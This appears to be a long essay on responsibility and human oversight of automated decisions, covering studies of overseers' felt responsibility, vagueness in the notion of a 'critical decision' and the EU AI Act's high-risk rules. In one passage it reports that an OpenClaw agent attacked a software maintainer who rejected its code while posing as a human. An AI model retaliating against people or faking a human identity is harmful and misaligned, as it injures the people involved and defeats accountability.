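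This last point weakens the case for the machine. If the physician did nothing blameworthy, we could stop blaming her and let her keep making the decisions. She could then explain her choice to the dead patient's family, which a machine can't do. Danaher answers that our habits of blame are hard to change and that machines might help us break them. That may be so, but he doesn't test this in his paper, and people do blame machines. When they can't, they sometimes blame the victims.

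Danaher also considers the objection that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. After journalists reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, researchers showed that several plausible standards of fairness can't all be met at once. A programmer has to write down the compromise between them, which a judge can leave vague. Danaher accepts that some systems work like this, but says we can also build opaque ones and may sometimes prefer them for tragic choices.

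Danaher's argument recommends removing people from decisions in which a conflict of values burdens whoever decides. It is hard to see why the people affected should prefer this. The same conflict gave Jonas, the applicant with savings and a disabled brother, his reason to ask for an explanation, so this is the kind of decision in which someone like him most needs a person involved.

Organisations could also call a choice tragic simply to avoid responsibility for it. Danaher discusses Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising categories by saying that its recommendation system was complex, although it controlled the system and profited from it. He would require people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. For unexpected harms, he suggests social insurance funds that would compensate victims without making any individual liable.

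The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reviewed Danaher's paper sympathetically for Jotwell in 2022, but she expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps. She thinks his argument works well for content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other users don't have to. If a program did the job equally well, nobody would have to suffer. But the harm to moderators presumably comes mostly from looking at the posts. That is a good reason to automate the work, even if somebody at the company answered for every post the program removed.

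Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, counts Danaher, along with Mainz and colleagues, among the rare exceptions in a debate that takes the value of responsibility for granted. Gogoshin goes further than they do and argues that the practice of praising and blaming people is fundamentally flawed, so machines threaten little of value by disrupting it. But Gogoshin also describes a view, defended by Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that blame is good for the person who receives it, because people become sensitive to moral reasons partly through others' reactions to what they do. If they are right, an official whom an applicant confronts may learn something that makes her better at her job and perhaps a better person, and premise 4 leaves out this benefit.

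Da Silva allows that a responsibility gap can be bad in some respect without being bad overall. Whether it calls for a response may then depend on its consequences, such as whether it leaves many people without compensation for severe harm. This is consistent with Mainz and colleagues' claim, but it also means that the reason they give will be most easily outweighed where errors are grave and the victims have no other remedy.

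### A person who can only take the blame

A scapegoat bears the blame but has no real answer to give the victim, so v(h) is close to zero. This breaks our assumption so far that the victim gets something in return for the burden placed on the responsible person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the person at the controls of an automated system may absorb the blame that belongs to those who designed it or profit from it.

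In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine limits what they can do. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after the problem began, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

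A simulated AI system had blocked some of the actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four or two actions, or had only one. In the first nine rounds, a correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

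People who had only one option felt less responsible than those who had more. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility about equally. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

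But people with a single option also made the best decisions, since they could hardly go wrong in the first nine rounds. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the machine made people safer only when it gave them a single option, which also took away much of their sense of responsibility. They could still reject that option, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

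The results are also more worrying than Faas and colleagues suggest. In the last round, no available action would have saved the drone, yet people with several options still felt more responsible than people with one. So a choice that makes no difference may be enough to make someone feel responsible, and an organisation could exploit this to find a scapegoat. However, the groups with more options had also crashed more often in earlier rounds, which may have influenced how they felt about the last crash. The participants were not trained overseers, nothing real was at stake, and the researchers did not ask how responsible the drone's operator was.

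How responsible people feel is one thing, and how much they contribute is another. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the contribution. They define a person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about her decisions that is left once we know what the machine recommended:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is her decision, Y is the machine's recommendation, and H is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if she always follows the machine, since we can then predict everything she does, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations. Suppose a machine recommends refusing half of all claims. An official who departs from its recommendation in one case out of ten, equally often in both directions, scores about 0.47. With one departure in a hundred cases, she scores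 about 0.08.

In their first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A classification system showed its result with a red or green light. The weaker of the two systems was right 69% of the time and the better one 87%. Half of the students had a harder task and, working alone, could do only about as well as the weaker system, while the others could match the better one. The table compares the responsibility that an ideal user of the system would have with the responsibility that Douer and Meyer measured.

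| Student's ability | System | Ideal user | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

A person who works with a much better machine and uses it sensibly contributes only 12%. The machine makes most of the decisions, even if her job title may make her the decision-maker. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't ensure that she contributes anything meaningful.

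The students in that position actually contributed 46%, but they relied too much on what they saw, and so told good items from bad less well than the system did alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the lights. If this happened in a benefits office, officials would have more to answer for, partly because they would have made more mistakes.

A low score on this measure doesn't prove that someone is a scapegoat. An official who judges every claim herself may nearly always reach the same result as an excellent machine. She would score close to 0 because her decisions are easy to predict from the machine's recommendations, even though she could explain every one of them. A low score is a warning sign when the official has no judgment of her own to report.

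### Authority, training and volunteers

Holding a person responsible would be fairer if she had real authority over the decision. She would need to be able to reject a recommendation, have time to do so, and know enough to tell when she should, which, according to Baum and colleagues, often requires an explanation of the machine's reasons. But both experiments suggest that this authority can reduce accuracy when the machine is better than she is. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 3% of 10,000 eligible applicants, and officials with the power to overrule it raise this to 4%. Everyone wrongly refused would then have somebody to ask about the decision, but there would be 400 of them instead of 300.

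It may be better to give the official authority to reopen a claim after a complaint, or to suspend the system when complaints pile up. She would then have real power and could answer for how she uses it, though not for the original refusal. She wouldn't have to second-guess thousands of decisions that are mostly right.

Training might make overseers more than scapegoats if it improves their judgment. In the model Douer and Meyer use, a person's contribution depends mainly on how good she is compared with the machine. With the better system, the ideal share rises from 12% for a weak inspector to 47% for a strong one. But if the machine improves faster than people do, their share shrinks again.

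Practice alone may not teach people to use the machine's advice well. The students had 50 practice rounds with each system and learned after every decision whether it was right. In the next 50 rounds, the weaker students still relied too little on the better system. Instruction, such as telling them how accurate each system was, might have helped more. Training also seems to do little to reduce the opposite problem, complacency towards a machine that is nearly always right.

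The last reply is that a person can take responsibility voluntarily. Elinor Mason, whose view Gogoshin discusses, thinks people can become responsible for their own biases, even ones they couldn't control, by taking responsibility for them. On her view, they have no duty to do this, and its value lies in personal relationships. They can also take responsibility only for their own actions. An official could therefore take responsibility for approving a biased recommendation, but probably not for a refusal she never saw.

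Blame is especially hard to take on. According to Da Silva, Kiener raises a dilemma for the idea that a chief executive or military commander fills a responsibility gap because of her role. If she is to blame for the harm, there was no gap, and if she isn't, her role can't make her blameworthy. Kiener instead proposes that some people can take responsibility afterwards and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. But David Enoch, whose work Kiener draws on, doubts that anyone can choose to be blameworthy. Da Silva adds that even an apology may fail if it comes from a new chief executive who had no part in what happened.

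However, victims may not need the volunteer to be blameworthy. She can listen to them, find out what happened, reverse the decision and promise changes without pretending that the error was her fault. But if the office makes a junior employee sign for every decision as a condition of keeping her job, that employee hasn't taken responsibility in any sense that should satisfy the applicants. Neither experiment tests whether volunteers give better answers, since the researchers assigned the roles.

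In some arrangements, there may be nobody to volunteer. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that better standards and more transparency can't always make accountability possible. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to compile 20 conditions that they think can make it impossible, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

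They claim that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement stays the same, but they accept that people can change the arrangement. For instance, a software project could refuse contributions from agents whose operators don't identify themselves. The maintainer would then at least know whom to ask, though the operator might have little to say about why the agent acted as it did.

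## How vague the notion of a critical decision is

A government that wants a person to answer for every critical decision has to know which decisions are critical. Mainz and colleagues admit that the word is fuzzy. But it is unclear in several ways, and fixing one may not fix another.

Philosophers usually call a word vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Old", "bald" and "rich" are vague in this sense. We can know that a man is 58 and still not know whether to call him old. A description that merely lacks detail has a different problem. Soames (2023), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that he had two children, both over 21. She replied that this was too vague, because his insurance sometimes covered children up to their 26th birthday, so she needed their ages.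 Soames agrees that he had been too unspecific, but the officer could apply her rule once she knew the ages.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* adds that many cases are borderline only relative to a particular way of settling them. An official may be unable to tell from a form how much harm a wrongful refusal would do, but might learn by phone that the applicant is about to lose her flat. A case is absolutely borderline only if no inquiry could settle it.

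### Four sources of unclearness

The official may know all the facts about a decision, including how bad an error would be for the applicant and how probable it is, and still be unsure whether the decision is critical. The notion is vague in the classic sense, because there is no sharp point at which a loss becomes bad enough. Losing 2,000 euros is bad enough and losing one euro isn't, but nobody can name the exact amount in between where that changes.

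She may also not know how to weigh the factors against each other. The parking fine, the benefit refusal and the organ allocation each ranked first under a different rule. An exact cut-off for each factor wouldn't solve this, because she would still have to work out how to treat a decision that is above one cut-off and below another.

The list of factors is also open-ended. Mainz and colleagues end theirs with "and so on and so forth", and someone could reasonably add whether the damage is reversible or whether the applicant can appeal. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* contrasts words like "bald", which describe a continuum, with "religion", which the philosopher William Alston said involves several criteria. Two people could agree on every fact about a community that has rituals but no god and still disagree about whether it has a religion.

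Finally, the standard for a critical decision depends on context. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is tall in some populations but not in others. A decision about 2,000 euros may be among the gravest that a parking authority makes but among the least grave in a transplant hospital. We can remove this unclearness by saying what we are comparing with. But "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and so does "critical for a benefits office".

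### One euro at a time

Classic vagueness gives rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Suppose a series of benefit decisions differ only in how much a wrongful refusal would cost the applicant. The paradox then runs as follows:

1. A decision is critical if a wrongful refusal would cost the applicant 2,000 euros.
2. If a decision about some number of euros is critical, so is an otherwise identical decision about one euro less.
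3. Therefore, a decision about one euro is critical.

The conclusion follows after 1,999 steps and is absurd, although the first premise seems true and the second is hard to deny, since one euro hardly ever matters. We can also run the argument upwards. If a decision about one euro isn't critical, and one more euro never makes a decision critical, then a decision about 2,000 euros isn't critical, and neither is one about two million. An applicant and a finance ministry could therefore use the same principle to reach opposite conclusions.

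A similar argument works for error probability, if we lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point at a time. It works less well for complexity. Adding a second, conflicting value to a decision that involves only one can be a large change, so the claim that a single step never matters is much less tempting.

Sometimes one euro does matter. If a landlord evicts tenants once they owe 1,400 euros, an applicant may lose her flat if a refusal leaves her 1,400 euros behind, but not if it leaves her 1,399 euros behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against giving up too early on finding such a boundary. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends, though people ask where it begins as if there were no answer. Still, applicants have different landlords and savings, so an office that has to classify a whole kind of decision can't rely on one tenant's threshold.

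### A hidden line, many lines or degrees of truth

Most philosophers reject the second premise. In standard logic, this means that there is a smallest critical amount, say 743 euros. Epistemicists accept this and say that we can't know what it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. If the line is at 743 euros, someone who judges a decision about 743 euros to be critical is right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same about 742. He thinks the line's position depends on how a great many people use the word "critical", which makes it as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. Many critics find it hard to believe that such imprecise usage could fix an exact amount.

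Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* gives a classic account on which we can draw the line for a vague word in many admissible places. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for "critical" anywhere between 300 and 1,200 euros. Wherever we draw it, a decision about 2,000 euros is critical and one about 100 euros is not. A decision about 700 euros is critical on only some of the lines, so it is neither true nor false that it is critical. The second premise is false, because every admissible line makes some step fail, though different lines make different steps fail. An odd consequence is that it is true that there is a smallest critical amount, but not true of any particular amount that it is the smallest.

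Others hold that truth comes in degrees. The claim that a decision is critical might be completely true at 1,200 euros, completely false at 300, and half true at 750. If it loses truth evenly in between, each step of the argument is wrong by only 1/900, but the small errors add up. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that this replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". (Degrees of truth aren't degrees of criticality. It may be completely true both of a 2,000-euro refusal and of an organ allocation that they are critical, although one is far more critical than the other.)

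The limits of 300 and 1,200 euros in these examples are arbitrary too. We are unsure where the borderline cases begin, just as we are unsure when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though some deny that it exists.

On all the theories, the decision about 2,000 euros is critical and the decision about one euro isn't, but none of them helps an office find the line between the two. On one theory the line can't be known, so the office can't use it, and the other two give no reason to draw it at 700 euros rather than 701.

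Whether a decision is critical depends on how much it matters that someone can be held responsible for it. This is a moral question, so the office doesn't seem able to settle it just by defining "critical". In a standard example of moral vagueness, which Wen mentions, many people think that one may kill one person to save a billion but not to save five, and they can't say at what number it becomes permissible. Redefining "permissible" doesn't seem to settle this, because we want reasons for a moral decision and a new way of using words doesn't provide any. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, reports that several philosophers make this objection to purely linguistic accounts of moral vagueness.

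Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, concludes that if there are moral facts, some of them are vague. Wen replies that a linguistic account of vagueness can allow for moral facts, while *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the view that moral terms, too, have sharp boundaries we cannot know. Asgeirsson cites Russ Shafer-Landau's objection that epistemicism would leave us with implausibly many unknowable moral truths. Whichever view is right, a government that defines "critical" as "1,000 euros or more" settles what its regulation requires, but doesn't make it true that someone refused 999 euros has a weaker claim to an answer than someone refused 1,000.

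### Da Silva's threshold

Da Silva's condition that the threatened harm must be more than de minimis is vague in the same way. He accepts that a wide range lies between a one-dollar overcharge and harm to vital interests, and that someone could even set the threshold low enough for one dollar to count. He writes that he "cannot solve the Sorites Problem here" for small losses to many customers, but the same problem arises for a single customer whose overcharge grows one cent at a time.

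Some harms are still clearly too small to need a response, but the condition is little help in judging a loss of 50 or 100 dollars.

Da Silva justifies having a threshold by the cost of responding, which suggests a partial solution to the vagueness. If it costs 15 euros to process a refund, then a refund of less than 15 euros costs more to process than the customer gets back. This gives a precise threshold with a good reason behind it, but only for refunds, because nobody can say to the nearest euro what an apology or an honest account is worth.

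### Decisions that are hard to compare

The claim that responsibility matters more for more critical decisions does not require a line between critical and non-critical decisions. We can see which of two people is taller without knowing whether either counts as tall. Similarly, we can know that losing 900 euros is worse than losing 800 without knowing whether either loss is bad enough to make a decision critical.

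But the claim requires that we can compare decisions. This is easy if they differ in only one factor, or if one is higher on every factor. It is harder if one could do more harm and the other involves a more difficult conflict of values.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, argue that comparisons of this kind are often themselves vague. In their example, Bill has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse, and we imagine a series of versions of her, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first version is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy as he is, but no single small improvement seems to be the one that changes the comparison.

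We can do the same with two benefit decisions that are equally likely to be mistaken. One is a simple check of an applicant's income, with 2,000 euros at stake. The other is a hardship claim like that of Jonas, whose savings an official had to weigh against his brother's needs. With 50 euros at stake, the hardship claim is less critical than the income check, but with 1,999 euros at stake it is more critical, because the decision is much harder and almost as much money is at stake. The order changes somewhere between 50 and 1,999 euros, but we can't say at what amount.

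D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain such cases with aggregation functions, which are rules for combining rankings on several dimensions into one overall ranking. The context usually excludes some rules but leaves several admissible. One thing is definitely healthier, or more critical, than another only if it ranks higher under every admissible rule. Many comparisons can still be definite. If we admitted only expected harm and a ranking by badness, it would be unclear whether the organ allocation or the benefit refusal was more critical, but the parking fine would definitely be the least critical.

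They also apply a famous result about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose we have at least three decisions to compare and know only how they rank on each factor. We might want a rule that gives a complete and consistent ranking and also meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It puts one decision above another whenever the first is higher on every factor.
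- It compares two decisions without regard to how any third one ranks.
- It doesn't let any single factor overrule all the others every time.

Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule exists. If we rank decisions by badness and use the other factors only to break ties, we meet the first three conditions but violate the last.

Because people use words like "healthy" successfully, D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that at least one of Arrow's conditions or assumptions must not apply to most such words, rather than that the words are incoherent. They think several admissible rules will then usually remain. Critical decisions offer an obvious way to escape the theorem, because we can measure probabilities and some harms on scales that carry more information than a ranking. For complexity, however, we can at best say that one decision involves a harder conflict than another. In *Multidimensional Concepts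 and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel argue that the apparent impossibility of combining dimensions with such different scales depends on too restrictive a view of measurement.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain cases where neither of two options seems better. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sets out the main views. Ruth Chang would say that the options may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. John Broome and others think the comparison is vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour a version of this view on which one option is always at least as good as the other, even if it is indeterminate which.

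If the two benefit decisions are on a par, the claim about critical decisions implies nothing about which of them needs a responsible person more. If the comparison is vague, one of them may need a responsible person more, but nobody can say which. Either way, a government that can afford an official for only one of them has the same practical problem of choosing between them.

The views recommend different solutions, however. Those who blame vagueness often suggest adopting one precise version of the comparison, even though the choice of version is arbitrary. Chang thinks that a person who commits to an option creates a new reason for it, but it is hard to see how a ministry could create a reason against Jonas by committing to weigh savings heavily.

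If we ask directly what an answer would be worth to the people affected, we no longer need an arbitrary weight for error probability. But we still have to compare what hearing the reasons is worth to a claimant like Jonas with what an answer is worth to someone who lost more money, and some pairs of cases will remain hard to rank.

### Ways to draw a line

A duty to name a responsible person for every critical decision needs a sharp line between critical decisions and others, because an office either names someone or doesn't. Asgeirsson describes how Timothy Endicott, who wrote *Vagueness in Law* (2000), illustrates the difficulty of drawing such a line. The law requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time". If a long row of otherwise identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the one before, a court will have to let one of them go and try his neighbour,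 who waited only a day less. The court then treats like cases differently, and nobody could have predicted where it would draw the line.

One remedy is to stipulate a line, for example at 1,000 euros. Such a line is predictable and easy to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we judge stipulations by how simple and fruitful they are and by how well they preserve ordinary usage. A line drawn among the borderline cases preserves ordinary usage well, because it doesn't reclassify any clear cases. But Endicott points out that precise rules can also be arbitrary, when they no longer reflect the reasons for having a law. An applicant with no savings may suffer more from losing 900 euros than a better-off one from losing 1,100. An office could also avoid the duty by splitting a claim for 1,800 euros into two decisions about 900 euros each.

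Leaving the judgment to officials would let them consider the missing savings. Endicott thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the loss of predictability. But somebody would then have to check whether each automated decision was critical, and the office would save little by automating. If officials instead judge whole kinds of decisions in advance, they can't consider one applicant's savings. They may also have an interest in the result if they would have to answer for the decisions.

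A cautious government could treat every doubtful case as critical, though this would cost more. The line between critical and uncritical decisions would then be at the bottom of the doubtful range. It would still be vague, but misplacing it would do less damage, because any decision just below it would be very nearly a clear case of an uncritical decision.

The duty could also come in grades. For instance, an official might judge the clearly critical claims and take up the doubtful ones only after a complaint. The table compares these options for an office with 10,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are clearly critical, 3,000 doubtful and 5,000 clearly not critical. As before, it costs 20 euros for an official to judge a claim and 200 euros to take up a complaint. Applicants complain about 5% of the doubtful claims.

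| Rule | Claims an official judges | Complaints an official takes up | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear cases count | 2,000 | 0 | €40,000 |
| A line that splits the doubtful cases in half | 3,500 | 0 | €70,000 |
| Doubtful cases count as critical | 5,000 | 0 | €100,000 |
| Graded duty | 2,000 | 150 | €70,000 |

The stipulated line and the graded duty cost the same here. The line gives half of the doubtful applicants an official's judgment and the other half nothing. Under the graded duty, all of them can get an answer on request, but from an official who didn't make the decision. The graded duty has two vague boundaries instead of one, but less depends on each, since someone just below the upper boundary can still complain.

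Some duties can vary almost continuously. If an official spends a minute on a complaint for every 50 euros at stake, she spends 40 minutes on a loss of 2,000 euros and about a second less on a loss of 1,999. But being named in a letter doesn't come in degrees and, on Kiener's account, neither does being answerable.

### Whether to define or to deliberate

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) criticises people who build AI systems for resorting to definitions too quickly. It argues that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness of "safe", and that developers also have to deliberate with the people a system affects. The same argument would apply to "critical".

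Dobbe and colleagues connect three common approaches to AI safety with three theories of vagueness. Some researchers assume that there is a correct answer and try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, much as epistemicists assume that a vague word has an exact but unknown boundary. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour can be hard to observe, and that observing it closely may amount to surveillance. Critics who think that no scheme can capture all human values tend to reject certain systems outright, and one of them has compared facial recognition to plutonium. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead to something better. A third group treats words like "fair" as fuzzy and agrees on a measure to use for the time being. This leaves the difficult choices to someone else, as when the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law let providers choose the precise technical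 solutions.

Dobbe and colleagues instead adapt Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They want developers to create channels for feedback and dissent at every stage, from formulating the problem to running the finished system. People should be able to leave a system or argue for changing it, and developers should keep the option of not building it. For a benefits office, this could mean that claimants help decide which refusals need a responsible person, and can reopen the question when complaints show that the office has overlooked something. *Moral Vagueness* gives this approach some support, since it treats vagueness about moral issues as a sign that we have left room for debate and negotiation.

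One objection is that deliberation can't settle an absolutely borderline case either. If no inquiry could establish whether a decision about 700 euros is critical, claimants and officials can't establish it by meeting. They can only choose where to draw the line, and although their choice may be more legitimate than one the ministry made without them, it would be no more accurate. Choosing who takes part raises a similar problem, because Dobbe and colleagues want to include "sufficient perspectives", which is also vague. They recognise that including more people can make it harder to reach a result, and mention concerns that organisations increasingly co-opt participation.

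The objection is right about the last euro, but Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" broadly, for almost any lack of agreed standards, and deliberation can do more about the other causes of unclarity. Claimants may know that 700 euros is a month's rent for most of them, which could show that a case that seemed doubtful was never borderline. They may notice that the office's list leaves out whether an appeal arrives in time, or give reasons for weighing a disabled brother's needs more heavily than a new boiler.

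Formal methods can also help even if the notion of a critical decision stays vague. If the participants can't agree on one set of weights but can rule some out, the office can calculate which decisions rank higher under every remaining set. It can then assign its officials to those decisions first and bring only the unresolved comparisons back to the meeting.

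## How laws and AI companies decide which decisions need a person

Lawmakers usually list kinds of decisions, score them, or ask how strongly a decision affects someone, and rarely try to define a critical decision. An office can apply each of these methods, but they use different factors, set different thresholds for when a decision needs a person, and give that person different jobs.

### The EU's list

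The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. It defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition leaves out complexity, and the Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Expected harm would fit the definition, and so would most of the engineers' risk matrices.

A benefits office doesn't have to do this calculation, because EU legislators sorted the uses of AI in advance. They banned some, such as social scoring, no matter who supervises the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices. High-risk uses are the next level down and are lawful under certain conditions. Some are in products that already need outside safety checks. The rest are in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education,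 employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the annex applies to benefits. A system is high-risk if a public authority is meant to use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These include unemployment, sickness and housing benefits, but not tax remission, which isn't a benefit as such, even if it is worth as much to a family.

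Neither the sum at stake nor the error rate affects the classification. A machine is high-risk whether it wrongly refuses 3% of eligible applicants or three in a million. Adding an official who makes the final decision doesn't change the classification either. The Commission argues that it depends on the system's purpose, which stays the same whether or not a person is involved.

But the Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system fits this description. Robodebt used a fixed formula that divided a year's income by 26, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act despite the harm it did.

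### The exemption for systems without significant risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. This resembles Da Silva's threshold and seems just as vague. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to define a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration and by whom it could affect, according to a text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces. The final Act has no such definition. Instead, Article 6(3) exempts a system that is intended to do one of four things:

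- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people can't get the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as her health or economic situation.

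In the draft guidelines, the Commission treats these four conditions as the whole test, with no separate assessment of whether the risk is significant. A system that meets one of them is exempt even if some risk remains. Otherwise it is high-risk, even if its provider can show that it hardly ever does harm. The Commission also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Most doubtful systems would therefore still count as high-risk.

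This makes the classification depend on what the machine contributes rather than on the amount of harm. The table shows how the Commission would classify some systems that help an official with benefit claims.

| What the system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Suggests which official should handle the claim | Not on the list |
| Points the official to the relevant laws and guidelines | May be exempt |
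| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answers legal questions about this applicant's claim | High-risk |
| Flags claims for an official to check for fraud | High-risk |
| Recommends whether to pay | High-risk |

The distinction is roughly between supplying information and evaluating a case. The Commission holds that even sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" involves a value judgment and so isn't a narrow procedural task. This distinction is the closest the Act comes to considering complexity, and it resembles Alrawashdeh's between derivative and original decisions. But it applies to the machine's part in the decision, so the list includes both a machine that decides whether Marta's income is below the limit and one that weighs Jonas's savings against his brother's needs.

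Supplying facts can also do harm, because a chatbot could misread Marta's income, as the office did, and still be exempt. The Commission says the official must review what the chatbot tells her, so the safety of the exemption depends on how well she does that.

Providers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document their reasons and register the system, and an authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider in doubt can ask the national authority or a Commission help desk.

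The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were due by February 2026, but the Commission presented its draft in May and invited comments until 23 July. No final version seems to have appeared since, and there is no formal timetable for one, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

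The duties have also been delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that a 2026 amendment moved the start for uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one standard by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the amendment changed little and mainly provided more time. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system may have until August 2030 to comply.

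### What can put a new use on the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. That comparison is often easier than deciding whether a use is risky in absolute terms.

*Article 7* lists the factors the Commission must consider, which include how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, but not how complex the decision is. To judge how bad the harm could be, the Commission considers its intensity, the number of people it could affect and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group. To judge probability, it considers whether harm has already happened and whether there are serious concerns about how likely it is. The Commission must also consider how widely people use the system, what data the system processes, how far it acts on its own and whether a person can override it.

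Several other factors don't appear among the three that Mainz and colleagues name:

- **Reversibility.** The Commission must ask how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse.
- **Dependence.** It matters whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome.
- **Unequal power.** People may be vulnerable towards whoever uses the system because of their age, knowledge, or economic or social circumstances.
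- **Existing protection.** The Commission must look at whether EU law already provides effective redress, but it may not count claims for damages.
- **Benefits.** The good the system is likely to do also counts.

Reversibility could be part of an error's badness. Dependence and unequal power are separate factors, because they limit what the victim can do about an error even when they don't make it worse or more frequent. Someone whose insurer keeps making mistakes can often switch to another, but Jonas has no other benefits office to apply to, so demanding reasons is one of the few things he can do. This seems a good reason to include both factors in any account of when answerability matters.

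Leaving out damages makes sense if redress means more than money. A quick way to have a decision reversed might count as a reason to leave a new use off the list, but a right to sue for 2,000 euros wouldn't.

A system's benefits are a reason to let an office use it, and may outweigh the harm, but they don't weaken the claims of people wronged by its decisions. Article 7 combines the question of how strictly to regulate a system with that of what the office owes those people. This is reasonable for a legislator, but it makes the list a poor definition of a critical decision.

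### What an overseer has to be able to do

If a system is classified as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must let overseers understand what the system can't do, interpret its output, override it in any particular case, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A system is either high-risk or not, but how much oversight it needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context.

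The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office must also tell applicants that it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

None of this requires a person to judge each claim. A government could have a few people supervise the machine from Mainz and colleagues' example while it decides 10,000 claims. They could answer for how they supervised it, but not for refusing Jonas's claim, because they may never have opened his file.

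The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias also seems weak, given how little training helps. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and so not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an official with two minutes per claim will rely on the machine even if its manual clearly warns her not to.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. A government may therefore do without the second person even when a false match could lead to a mistaken arrest, which is among the worst errors such systems can cause.

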